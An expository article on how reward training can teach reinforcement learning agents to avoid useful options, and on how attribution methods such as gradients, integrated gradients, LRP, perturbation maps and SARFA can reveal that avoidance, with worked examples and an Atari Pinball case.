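# Detecting learned avoidance in reinforcement learning agents with attribution methods

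## What learned avoidance is and why a score can hide it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by reward. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, receives numbers that measure how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Learned avoidance is when training makes an agent tend not to use or approach something available in its environment, whether or not doing so would have increased its reward. A game-playing agent may finish every level and never touch a bonus object, and a simulated robot hand may hold still rather than risk dropping a pen. Attribution methods are one way to detect this avoidance. They give each part of the agent's input a number for how much it contributed to a chosen output of its neural network. When the input is an image, these numbers can be drawn over it as a heatmap, called a saliency map.

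Detecting learned avoidance is not an established subfield, and it has no single founding paper. The evidence comes from related work on saliency maps, failures of exploration, the analysis of agents' behaviour, and shortcuts, which are cues that predict reward in training but are not what the task is about. Some researchers think attribution maps reveal avoidance that scores hide. Critics reply that only changing the environment and watching what the agent then does can confirm avoidance, while others want to examine the network's internals. All three approaches need an account of what avoidance is and how training produces it.

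### Policy, return and value

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. The policy is the rule, here usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, often with later rewards discounted, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. A game keeps its own score, which may differ from the return because the people who train the agent can define its reward differently.

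The value function estimates the agent's future return, either from a state or from taking an action in a state. The estimate for an action in a state is called a Q-value. Many agents take the action with the highest Q-value. If an action's Q-value is too low, the agent does not take it, even when it is the best action available.

### Situations that look alike from outside

If an agent never picks up a coin on the floor of a maze, there are at least three possible explanations.

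The agent may ignore the coin. In that case the coin is in view but does not affect the agent's choice, so the agent would walk the same path if someone moved the coin a metre to the left.

The agent may instead take the coin into account and steer around it. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) gives a clear example, with a danger zone in place of the coin. A point has to cross a plane to reach a target, and the plane contains a circular danger zone of radius 0.3. One parameter sets how pessimistic the training is about uncertain returns. Agents trained with more pessimism go around the zone, while agents trained with less are more likely to cut through it. The zone strongly influences the cautious agents even though they never touch it.

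The coin may also lie in a room that the agent never enters. Then it is missing from the visited states, the situations that the agent's own policy leads it into, and it makes no sense to ask how the agent responds to it, because the network has never had to respond. (In games that show the whole board at once the agent may have the room in view from afar. What it lacks is any experience of being there.)

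Avoiding an object is a missed opportunity only if a policy that used the object would have earned more return. Ameloot (2016), in *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability*, describes a learning algorithm that avoids by design. In one of his examples, a safe action always gives a reward of +1 and a risky action gives either +5 or −10. The algorithm flags the risky action the first time it has a bad outcome and never tries it again. If the two outcomes are equally frequent, the risky action gives −2.5 on average, so the agent loses nothing by avoiding it. But the same rule would lower the agent's return if it ruled out an action that gives a high reward on average and a bad outcome only sometimes. Ameloot's framework cannot measure this loss, because it counts an agent as optimal once it avoids aversive signals forever. A later section describes a separate measurement for telling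 harmful avoidance from harmless avoidance.

### The hot stove effect

Training for reward can teach an agent to avoid actions that would bring reward. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described this mechanism in people and organisations and called it the hot stove effect, after a cat that has been burned by a hot stove and will not jump even on a cold one. Fujikawa uses the same image in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*. Denrell and March showed that repeating what has worked can be enough to produce an aversion to risk and novelty, which observers usually attribute to temperament or culture.

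A learner can get stuck avoiding the better of two options. Suppose the safe option always gives a reward of 1, while the risky one gives 4 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of 1.5. The learner tries each once, then always takes the option with the higher average reward so far. Half the time, the first risky reward is −1, so the learner takes the safe option. The safe option's average stays at 1 however often the learner takes it, and the risky option's average stays at −1 because the learner never takes it again. The learner therefore keeps receiving 1 per round instead of an average of 1.5.

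In the other half of cases the first draw is 4, and the learner overrates the risky option by 2.5, an error of the same size as before. But it keeps choosing that option, and further draws pull the estimate down towards 1.5. Some of these learners still switch to the safe option for good. For example, a 4 followed by two losses gives an average of 0.67, which is below the safe 1. The risky option's running lead over the safe one is a random walk with steps of +3 and −2, and the chance that it ever falls below zero is about 0.75. So half of all learners abandon the better option after one draw, and roughly three quarters abandon it eventually.

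Denrell (2024) explains the general problem in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. An overestimate leads to more trials, which correct it, but an underestimate does not. The bias remains even when a bad impression makes the learner sample less rather than stop. Suppose payoffs vary around a true mean of zero with a standard deviation of 1. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Its expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of such learners end up below zero. This happens because an early average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6 after ten more samples, whereas an early average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3 after one more. Bayesian learners, who allow for sample size, are right on average across the population, but even so, most of them underestimate in the normally distributed case that Denrell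 analyses.

Bad luck only partly explains the avoidance. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), which has a similar example, attributes the problem to partial feedback, meaning that the learner sees the reward from the option it chose but not the reward the other option would have given. If the learner saw both rewards in every round, the unlucky −1 would soon be one observation among many.

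*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows that whether a learner that never explores can get stuck depends on whether a decoy exists. Let f\* be the true list of average payoffs and a\* the best option in it. A decoy is another list that the learner considers possible, with a different best option a′, where both lists give a′ the same payoff and that payoff is lower than the true payoff of a\*: f′(a′) = f\*(a′) < f\*(a\*). In the example above, the decoy is a world in which the risky option is worth −1. The safe option gives a reward of 1 in both that world and the real one, so a learner that keeps taking it can never find out which world it is in. For finite sets of possible payoff lists, Slivkins and colleagues prove that the greedy learner succeeds in the long run if no decoy exists. If one exists, the learner has some positive probability of choosing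 a′ forever after a single trial of each option. They extend the result to reinforcement learning in episodes. They acknowledge that the probability may be very small, so the theorem shows that agents can get stuck, but not how often they do. For choices among unrelated options, *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reports earlier proofs that such failures keep a substantial probability even when the learner starts with many samples of each option.

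Real agents do explore, commonly with ε-greedy, a rule that takes the apparently best action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. This does not always prevent learned avoidance. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) considered one lever that always pays 0 and another that pays 1 or −1 with equal chance. The two are equally good on average, yet if ε shrinks slowly enough that exploration never quite ends, the probability that the algorithm picks the certain lever tends to one. This happens even though the algorithm was not programmed to dislike risk, because after a bad draw it samples the risky lever less and so corrects its low estimate slowly.

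Haupt and Narayanan find that the bias is transient when the risky option is strictly better, but an agent whose training stops before the bias fades keeps the avoidance. They also prove that either of two corrections restores neutrality in the cases they analyse. One gives more weight to payoffs from actions the algorithm was unlikely to take, and the other adds a bonus to actions it has tried only a few times.

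### Avoidance through narrowed attention

So far, chance has caused the trap. Rich and Gureckis (2015) showed in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* that a learner can fall into the same trap in a world with no randomness if it attends to some features and neglects others.

Suppose each object may have either, both or neither of two features. Approaching an object with both features gives a reward of −5, approaching any other gives +1, and avoiding an object gives 0 and no information. A few early losses may suggest that Feature 1 alone causes them. If the learner then stops attending to Feature 2, objects with Feature 1 seem to give +1 on some occasions and −5 on others. If half of these objects also have Feature 2, the average reward for approaching them is −2, and avoiding them all seems sensible. But the half without Feature 2 would give +1. Because the learner no longer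 approaches any object with Feature 1, it gets no evidence that Feature 2 matters, so it keeps ignoring Feature 2 and avoiding these objects.

Rich and Gureckis simulated this with ALCOVE, an established model of how people learn categories, which adjusts its attention to each feature as it learns. They added two irrelevant features, making sixteen kinds of object, twelve of them good, and ran the model a thousand times in each of several conditions. When the model received feedback only on objects it approached, it learned to avoid the bad ones but also kept avoiding some of the good ones. With feedback on every object, it soon reached the maximum of 12 points per block of sixteen. The persistent bias also disappeared when they switched off attention learning, and when the model received the same amount of feedback but on randomly chosen objects. The model was therefore trapped because it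 lacked the particular observations that its own avoidance had removed, not because it had too little information overall.

People behave much the same way. In an experiment with 101 participants, cartoon bees stood in for the objects. Harvesting honey from a friendly bee earned 2 cents, and harvesting from a dangerous one cost 10. One group learned the outcome only when they harvested, while the other learned it every time. In a later test without feedback, participants who had received full information chose correctly on 81.5% of trials and the others on 71.5%. Noise alone does not explain the errors of the group with partial information, because their choices matched a rule based on a single feature on 83% of trials, compared with 74% for the full-information group. Later work by Rich and Gureckis found that people fall into this trap robustly, even with interventions meant to prevent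 it. *Examining the Relationship Between Selective Attention and the Formation of Learning Traps*, a study of 75 people, reports that people whose attention is more selective, especially early in learning, are more likely to fall into the trap.

None of these learners is a deep network, and "attention" here means a feature's weight in a psychological model, not an attribution computed from a trained network. Still, a policy that has learned to ignore a feature will likewise tend to avoid the situations where that feature would have been useful.

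### Early experience in deep reinforcement learning

Deep networks have a related tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) named this primacy bias in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their starkest demonstration, they let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged runner collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. Almost a million further steps of experience did not repair the damage. No one would train an agent that way in practice, but a milder version of the fault appeared with nine updates per step. In that setting, they gave the failed agent's stored experience to a copy with newly initialised networks, and the copy learned quickly.

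This distinguishes primacy bias from the hot stove effect, in which the learner lacks the data that would correct it. A network with primacy bias has adequate data but cannot learn from it. Nikishin and colleagues therefore proposed periodically reinitialising some or all of the network's layers while keeping the stored experience. On a set of control tasks, this raised mean performance, excluding the best and worst quarters of the runs, from 501 to 656 for one standard algorithm and from 569 to 762 for another.

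Penalties combine the two mechanisms. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Island Navigation, a grid world in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. Entering water incurs a heavy penalty and ends the episode, and only reaching the goal earns a reward. The agent receives a picture of the whole grid. To keep it from memorising one route, the researchers made four versions with different starts, goals and water cells, and drew one at random for each episode. They compared an ordinary Q-learning agent with one that also received its distance from the nearest water as input.

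The agent with the extra input learned low Q-values for cells beside the water and high ones for cells further inland, and it solved the task. The ordinary agent's Q-values fell everywhere. It explored a little at first, then stepped back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode ended at 100 steps. It avoided the water but did not reliably reach the goal. Mani and colleagues attribute this to bad early experiences. The comparison suggests, more specifically, that the agent failed to learn which feature separates dangerous cells from harmless ones and so treated them all as dangerous, which is close to the attentional trap.

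Mani and colleagues found a more extreme case in constrained training, where the agent maximises return subject to a cap on the expected cost of its failures. The agent had to turn a pen in a simulated robot hand, and dropping the pen counted as a failure with a cost of at most 1 per episode. As they lowered the cap for a standard method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the agent failed less and became more conservative. At a cap of 0.01, which allows roughly one dropped pen in a hundred episodes, it learned nothing of the task and did not move. Holding still was a missed opportunity only if some policy could turn the pen that reliably, and the experiment does not show whether one could.

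Periodic resets had worked well in 2022, but on Island Navigation they led to many more failures during training without significantly improving performance, presumably because an agent that has forgotten its caution has to enter the water again to relearn it. Mani and colleagues instead trained a second network to predict how many steps separate a state from a failure, and fed its output to the policy. The table gives their results for CPO with and without this addition, averaged over five training runs.

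| Task | Performance, CPO alone | Performance, with addition | Failures or cost, CPO alone | Failures or cost, with addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen (return; failures) | 4154 ± 1798 | 7176 ± 1392 | 6667 | 4797 |
| Driving in traffic (success rate; total cost) | 0.088 ± 0.1 | 0.47 ± 0.34 | 2715 | 1997 |
| Reaching a goal (return; cost rate) | 6.25 ± 3.28 | 11.63 ± 2.28 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
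| Pressing buttons (return; cost rate) | 0.91 ± 0.70 | 2.21 ± 1.16 | 1.64 | 1.53 |

The spreads are wide, and some of the other methods tested increased return only slightly. The table is also weaker evidence of excessive caution than it may appear. The plain agents earned less and failed more, but this could be because they misjudged where the danger was, not just because they were too timid. The oscillating agent and the motionless hand are clearer cases of avoidance.

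### What an average return leaves out

Theorists measure this kind of loss as regret, which is the best expected reward attainable in each round minus the reward received, summed over rounds. The learner that gave up the risky option collects 1,000 points in 1,000 rounds and has a regret of about 500. Calculating that regret requires knowing that the best option yields an average of 1.5 points per round. The learner's records contain only ones, and they would be the same in the decoy world, where the safe option is best and the regret is close to zero.

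On Island Navigation, the failure was clear from the return because the experimenters had placed the goal themselves and knew what return a good episode would earn. For most complex games, nobody knows the best attainable return. Agents are usually compared with human players and earlier agents, and an agent can beat both while leaving a large part of the game unused, as a Pinball agent discussed below did.

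Averaging can also hide avoidance, because it can mix opposite faults. In the bee experiment, participants with full information were clearly more accurate at test but did not earn significantly more points, partly because a handful of them approached nearly every bee. Over one round of the sixteen bees, the correct rule earns 24 cents, avoiding every bee with one suspect feature earns 16, and harvesting from all of them loses 16. A few participants who harvest from every bee can therefore cancel the advantage of many accurate ones, so comparing only average earnings would have missed the avoidance.

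Having a better policy for comparison does not always help either. In the two-option example, a policy that always takes the risky option scores half a point more per round on average than the safe policy. Over ten rounds, it still scores below the safe policy 17% of the time and ties with it another 21%.

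## How attribution maps are computed for an agent

To compute an attribution map, a researcher picks a frame of the game and one number that the network produces for that frame. The number can be the Q-value of an action, the value of the state, or a logit, which is the policy's score for an action before the network converts scores into probabilities. The choice of number can affect whether an avoided object appears on the map.

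### Choosing the output

Suppose an agent sees a path p, an enemy e and a bonus b. Each feature equals 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. The agent can advance or retreat, and training has given its network these Q-values:

Q(advance) = 2p − 3e = −1

Q(retreat) = p = 1

The agent therefore retreats. The enemy is the only reason it does not advance, yet the enemy gets an attribution of zero if we explain the retreat in the obvious way, by attributing Q(retreat), the value of the action the agent took. Q(retreat) does not depend on e, so it stays at 1 if the enemy disappears.

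The enemy shows up if the researcher attributes the difference between the two Q-values instead:

Q(retreat) − Q(advance) = −p + 3e = 2

Removing the enemy changes this difference from 2 to −1, so the agent advances and the enemy's attribution is 3. The path's attribution is −1, because an open path favours advancing. The bonus gets zero either way, because neither Q-value depends on it.

An agent avoids an object by not taking the actions that lead to it, so the evidence of avoidance is often in the Q-values of those actions.

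The same problem occurs in real agents. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that a Q-value reflects both how good the situation is and how much better one action is than the others. To isolate the second, they subtract the average Q-value over all actions, which estimates the action's advantage. With two actions, the advantage is half the difference above, so the enemy gets 1.5 and the path −0.5. With many actions, the average makes it harder to compare two specific actions. If a researcher knows which action would have led to the object, subtracting that action's Q-value is a more direct test.

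The two questions can have very different answers, as the score display in Pac-Man illustrates. In tests by Huber and colleagues, most methods often highlighted the display. SARFA, which is designed to explain the choice of action, did not highlight it in any of the Pac-Man maps they examined. The score is a good guide to how well the game is going, but a player does not need it to choose the next move.

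*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) lists linearity among the properties an attribution method should have, meaning that the map for a weighted sum of two functions should be the same weighted sum of their maps. If a method is linear, a researcher can use it to attribute the difference between two actions by computing a map for each action and subtracting one from the other. This does not work if the maps are first rescaled separately. In the example, if each map is stretched so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, the subtraction gives the enemy 0 and the irrelevant bonus −0.6.

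### Gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the derivative of the chosen output S with respect to each input pixel:

M(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

A gradient attribution map measures how much the network's output would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter. Standard software already computes derivatives to train networks, so it can compute the map in one forward pass, which produces the output, and one backward pass, which produces the derivatives.

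Gradient maps tend to be speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that this is because the derivative fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to a person. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image n times and average the resulting maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

In tests of SmoothGrad on image classifiers, noise of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well, and the maps changed little beyond 50 samples. SmoothGrad therefore takes up to about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used 20 samples when they applied SmoothGrad to game-playing agents.

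Saturation is a more serious problem for detecting avoidance. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. As x grows from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although f would fall to 0 if x were set to 0. An agent's response to an enemy can saturate in the same way, so that making the enemy slightly brighter changes nothing but deleting it would change the agent's action. The gradient map would then make an enemy that the agent steers around look like one it ignores. SmoothGrad helps only if its noise is large enough to reach beyond the flat region.

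The sign of a pixel's gradient shows whether making the pixel brighter would raise or lower the output, not whether the object there raises or lowers it. Smilkov and colleagues note that a dark ball on a bright background can have a negative gradient where a white ball on a dark background has a positive one. Many researchers discard the sign for this reason.

Some attribution methods multiply each pixel's gradient by its value. For a linear function, this gives each input's exact contribution to the total. However, a pixel with value 0 always gets zero attribution. If a hazard is black and the game codes black as 0, the hazard never appears on the map, even when the agent carefully avoids it.

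### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image. It fades the real image in from the baseline, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies each pixel's average by the amount the pixel has changed:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

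Here F is the output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the fade and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the input's change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in f. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that the method takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

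The result depends on the baseline, which *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes as an uninformative input to which the model gives a score near zero. A black image may work for an image classifier, but a game-playing agent also assigns a value to a black screen, and that value need not be small. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes gave a completely obscured frame a higher value than the unobscured frame.

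For detecting avoidance, a better baseline is often the same frame with only the object the agent may be avoiding erased. Every other pixel is identical in the two frames and gets zero attribution. By completeness, the attributions of the object's pixels sum to the change in output that its presence causes. This baseline requires redrawing the frame without the object, which is easy on a plain background and harder elsewhere.

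The input can also be faded in from the baseline along paths other than a straight line. These paths also satisfy completeness but can divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they provide other sets of axioms that uniquely identify the method.

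Shapley values come from the theory of how to share a cost or payoff among participants. Starting from the baseline, one adds the features one at a time in some order and credits each with the change it makes to the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues compare Shapley values with integrated gradients on the function min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input a half, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

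Shapley values take a lot of computation when the features are pixels. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and even a single ordering of them takes 10,000 runs of the network. Treating whole objects as features makes the calculation manageable, because three objects have only eight combinations of present and absent, and ten have 1,024. Some of these combinations may be unlike anything the agent saw in training, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such inputs could distort the attributions.

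### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards through the network. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, applied it to agents playing Atari games. The output's value is its initial relevance. Each neuron j then divides its relevance among the neurons i that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions zᵢⱼ:

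Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

The shares that neuron j passes back add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The pixel relevances therefore add up to the output, Σ Rₚ = f(x), which is called the conservation rule. An LRP map needs one forward and one backward pass, like a plain gradient, but it divides up the output itself, while a gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change.

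Conservation fixes the total but not how it is divided among the network's inputs. If we treat the difference −p + 3e = 2 from the example as a single neuron, the formula above gives the path −1 and the enemy 3. A common variant, the αβ-rule, handles positive and negative contributions separately, weighting them by α and β. With α = 1 and β = 0, which Beylier and colleagues used for Atari games, only positive contributions count, so the enemy gets 2 and the path gets 0. With α = 2 and β = 1, which they used for a simulated human arm, the enemy gets 4 and the path gets −2, and the total is 2 in all three cases.

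Dropping negative contributions can hide avoidance. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule assigns all of Q(advance) = 2p − 3e = −1 to the path and nothing to the enemy, even though the enemy is what makes advancing a bad idea. In a deep network, the enemy may still receive relevance, because an early neuron can respond positively to it and a later neuron can turn that signal into a low Q-value. But the rule discards inhibition at every layer where it applies.

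Beylier and colleagues chose LRP as their main method because its maps were sharper. In their version of Pong, gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation all put more than 60% of their attribution on the background, while LRP put more on the objects. That makes LRP maps easier to read, but a map can concentrate on objects the agent doesn't rely on. A later section covers tests of whether maps are faithful to the network.

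### Blurring or covering part of the frame

Perturbation methods change part of the input, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. They need only the agent's inputs and outputs, so they also work when a researcher cannot look inside the network.

The most basic version, occlusion, covers a small patch with one colour and records the fall in the output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, wanted to remove information without adding a new shape with sharp edges, so they used a blur. Their method has four steps:

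1. Make a blurred copy A of the current frame I.
2. Blend the copy into the frame around one location, using a mask M that is strongest at the centre and fades outwards: I′ = I(1 − M) + AM.
3. Run the network on the altered frame.
4. Compute half the squared change in the policy's logits, S = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖², and half the squared change in the value, S = ½(V(I) − V(I′))².

They repeated this at every fifth pixel across and down, so an 80-by-80-pixel frame required 256 altered frames per map. They then enlarged the result to fit the screen and showed the policy map in blue and the value map in red.

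In the example, we can treat the two Q-values as logits and delete each object instead of blurring it. Deleting the enemy raises Q(advance) from −1 to 2 and does not change Q(retreat), for a score of ½ × 3² = 4.5. Deleting the path lowers Q(advance) by 2 and Q(retreat) by 1, for a score of ½ × (2² + 1²) = 2.5. The bonus scores 0. The enemy scores highest without the researcher having to name the rejected action, because the score includes every action. But squaring removes the sign, so the map does not show that the enemy discourages advancing while the path encourages it. The score also counts changes that do not affect the choice. An object that raised both logits by 2 would score 4, although the probabilities of the two actions would stay the same.

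The type of perturbation also affects the map. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position uncertain but does not remove it. Greydanus and colleagues altered only the current frame, and their agents had memory, so an agent could still use information from earlier frames. On the black background of Pac-Man, covering an object with black effectively deletes it, whereas a grey patch adds something new. Huber and colleagues found that no method they tested did well with every kind of perturbation and output, and they advise researchers to decide what question they want to answer before choosing a method.

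On one graphics card, computing a map with blurred circles took about 23 seconds at a radius of 1 pixel, 2.6 seconds at a radius of 3 and 0.3 seconds at a radius of 10. Black patches two pixels wide took 2.8 seconds. RISE, which averages the output over thousands of random masks, took about 5 seconds with 3,000 masks. LIME, which deletes random combinations of image segments and fits a simple model to the results, took from about 1 to 34 seconds, depending largely on the number of segments. At 2.6 seconds per map, an episode of 2,000 frames would take almost an hour and a half.

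### SARFA

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) because earlier perturbation maps highlighted features that were irrelevant to the chosen action. In one example, the chess program Stockfish, playing white, moves a bishop to trap black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in this tactic, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so the earlier methods mark it as important. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive without affecting the move Stockfish chose, so a map that includes all actions highlights the pawn too.

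SARFA scores a feature in three stages. It first converts the Q-values into relative preferences, where â is the chosen action:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The fall in this preference when the feature is removed, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), measures specificity. If removing a feature lowers all Q-values by the same amount, as with the white queen, Δp is zero.

SARFA then measures relevance by comparing the agent's preferences among only the remaining actions before and after the removal. It computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between them, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and sets K = 1/(1 + D). K is 1 if the preferences stay the same and falls towards 0 as they change.

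Finally, SARFA takes the harmonic mean of the two:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The harmonic mean is low if either part is low. SARFA needs as many runs of the network as the perturbation method it builds on, plus a little arithmetic.

In the example, removing the enemy lowers the preference for retreating from 0.88 to 0.27, so Δp = 0.61. The only other action always has all of the remaining preference, so K = 1. The enemy scores 0.76 and the bonus scores 0. Removing the path makes retreating slightly more attractive, so its Δp is negative and the path does not count as a reason to retreat.

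With more than two actions, the relevance stage makes avoidance harder to detect. If the agent can also wait, with a Q-value of 0, removing the enemy makes advancing better than waiting, where before it was worse. This change in the ranking of the rejected actions lowers K to 0.55, so the enemy's score is 0.48 instead of the 0.59 it would have with K = 1. SARFA also reduces the black pawn's score by design, because the pawn is a distraction when explaining why Stockfish made its move, but the pawn is a large part of why Stockfish did not make the other bishop move. A difference between two Q-values is therefore the safer choice for finding what an agent avoids.

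### Good news and bad news in the value function

A map of the policy can show that an object affects the agent's choice, but not whether the agent expects the object to help or harm it. A signed attribution to the value function can. The simplest version removes the object and keeps the sign of the change:

V(s) − V(s′)

The result is positive if the agent expects more return with the object present and negative if it expects less. If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, V equals that Q-value, which is 1 in the example. Without the enemy, the agent would advance and expect 2, so the enemy scores 1 − 2 = −1. Without the path, it would expect 0, so the path scores +1. The bonus scores 0. Squaring the change and halving it, as Greydanus and colleagues did, gives the enemy and the path the same score of 0.5.

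The table compares several methods on this value and lists how much computation a map takes. The zeros for the enemy show that even sound methods can miss it.

| Method applied to V | Path | Enemy | Bonus | Cost of a map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients, blank baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 to 300 calls |
| Shapley values, blank baseline | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | One run per feature for each ordering |
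| Removal, keeping the sign | 1 | −1 | 0 | One run per object, plus the original |
| Removal, half the squared change | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | One run per object, plus the original |

Integrated gradients give the enemy zero attribution when the path and the enemy fade in together, because retreating is the best action at every step of the fade and Q(retreat) does not depend on the enemy. If the baseline is instead the same frame with only the enemy erased, they give it −1, as removal does. Shapley values fall in between because they average over the two orders in which the path and the enemy can be added. Adding the enemy after the path lowers the value by 1, while adding it before the path changes nothing.

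A signed map is especially useful for detecting learned avoidance because V is the agent's own estimate and can be wrong. If an unlucky early experience taught the agent to avoid a harmless object, that object can have a negative attribution even though it would have brought reward. The map shows only what the agent expects, so checking whether the expectation is justified requires comparing it with actual returns.

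The sign alone does not establish avoidance either. A display showing that the agent is on its last life may lower the value without changing any action. Conversely, an enemy that is easy to dodge may change the agent's route while barely affecting its expected return. A researcher therefore needs both the value map and a map of the choice between actions.

### Attention weights

Some networks contain attention units, which assign a weight to each region of the frame and pass on a weighted sum of what the regions contain. Beylier and colleagues cite several agent designs from 2019 that include such units to make the agents easier to interpret. The weights require no extra computation, because the network already computes them whenever it chooses an action. However, they are part of the network's calculation, not an attribution of its output.

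The difference matters because later layers can amplify, reverse or discard the information they receive. Suppose the path, enemy and bonus have weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and later layers multiply what each passes on by 5, −30 and 0. The result is 2 − 3 + 0 = −1, the same Q(advance) as before. The enemy determines the choice despite having the smallest weight, and the bonus, which has the largest, contributes nothing. (In a real network, removing the bonus might also shift weight to the other objects, which a removal test would reveal but the original weights would not.) Attention weights of this kind are also never negative, and the same weights can feed every action, so they cannot separate reasons to retreat from reasons to advance.

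Beylier and colleagues use "attention" to mean an object's share of the attribution, which they can compute even for networks without attention units.

### What avoidance looks like on a map

An object that the agent steers around should have a high attribution when the output being explained is the difference between the scores of the chosen action and the action that would approach the object. If the agent has learned to associate the object with harm, the object's signed attribution to the value function should be negative. The frame has to be one where the object affects the decision, since an enemy on the far side of the screen may have no attribution until the agent comes close.

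An object the agent ignores should score near zero for every action and for the value, even in frames where it is visible and could matter. Lapuschkin and colleagues found this pattern in an agent that played Atari Pinball. The flippers, which a human player uses to keep the ball in play, had no relevance in the agent's heatmaps throughout the game. The agent controlled the ball by nudging the table instead.

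Every attribution method needs an observation, so a region the agent never enters has no map. A missing map is easy to mistake for a low score, particularly after averaging over many frames. Beylier and colleagues note that in Space Invaders, an agent that fails to shoot produces frames with some objects missing. They computed their maps on a fixed set of frames from ten untrained and ten trained agents, which guaranteed that every object was present. A researcher can likewise place an agent in a room it has never visited and compute a map there, but a low score for a coin in that room would not show that training had taught the agent to ignore coins.

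## The case for attribution maps: they show what an agent leaves out

A high score does not show which objects an agent uses. A researcher could test this by moving or removing each object and watching how the agent reacts, but this works only for objects the researcher has thought of. Lapuschkin and colleagues add that a system has far too many possible inputs to test them all. An attribution map covers the whole frame at once. If something a human player would rely on gets no attribution in frame after frame, a person looking at the maps can notice the omission without having suspected it.

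The argument is strongest when a map also predicts behaviour, such as which change to the game will make the agent fail.

### The Pinball agent

The Pinball agent that ignored its flippers was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates a Q-value for every action from the last four frames. In earlier work, agents of this design scored above human level at Pinball. To see how the agent played, Lapuschkin and colleagues computed LRP maps for the actions it chose during a game.

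At the start of the game, the relevance is on the ball and on a pipe at the top right of the table. The agent nudges the table to steer the ball through the pipe exactly four times. Each pass scores points and changes an icon at the bottom of the screen, and the fourth also earns an extra ball. The icons have relevance during this stage. After the fourth pass, relevance shifts from the icons to a second pipe at the top left. The agent then nudges the ball across the table and bounces it through the second pipe again and again. A pinball machine penalises too much nudging with a tilt, but the agent never nudged often enough to trigger one.

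Someone watching the game without maps would see the nudging and the rising score. It would be harder to tell that the flippers play no part in the agent's decisions, since a player may leave them alone just because the ball is somewhere else. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that the maps make this evident from a single game, while a viewer without them would have to watch many more. The maps also suggest that the agent uses the icons to keep track of its passes, which the ball's path alone would not reveal. (Whether people notice such things without help is a separate question, which a later section takes up with agents that rely on hint pixels.)

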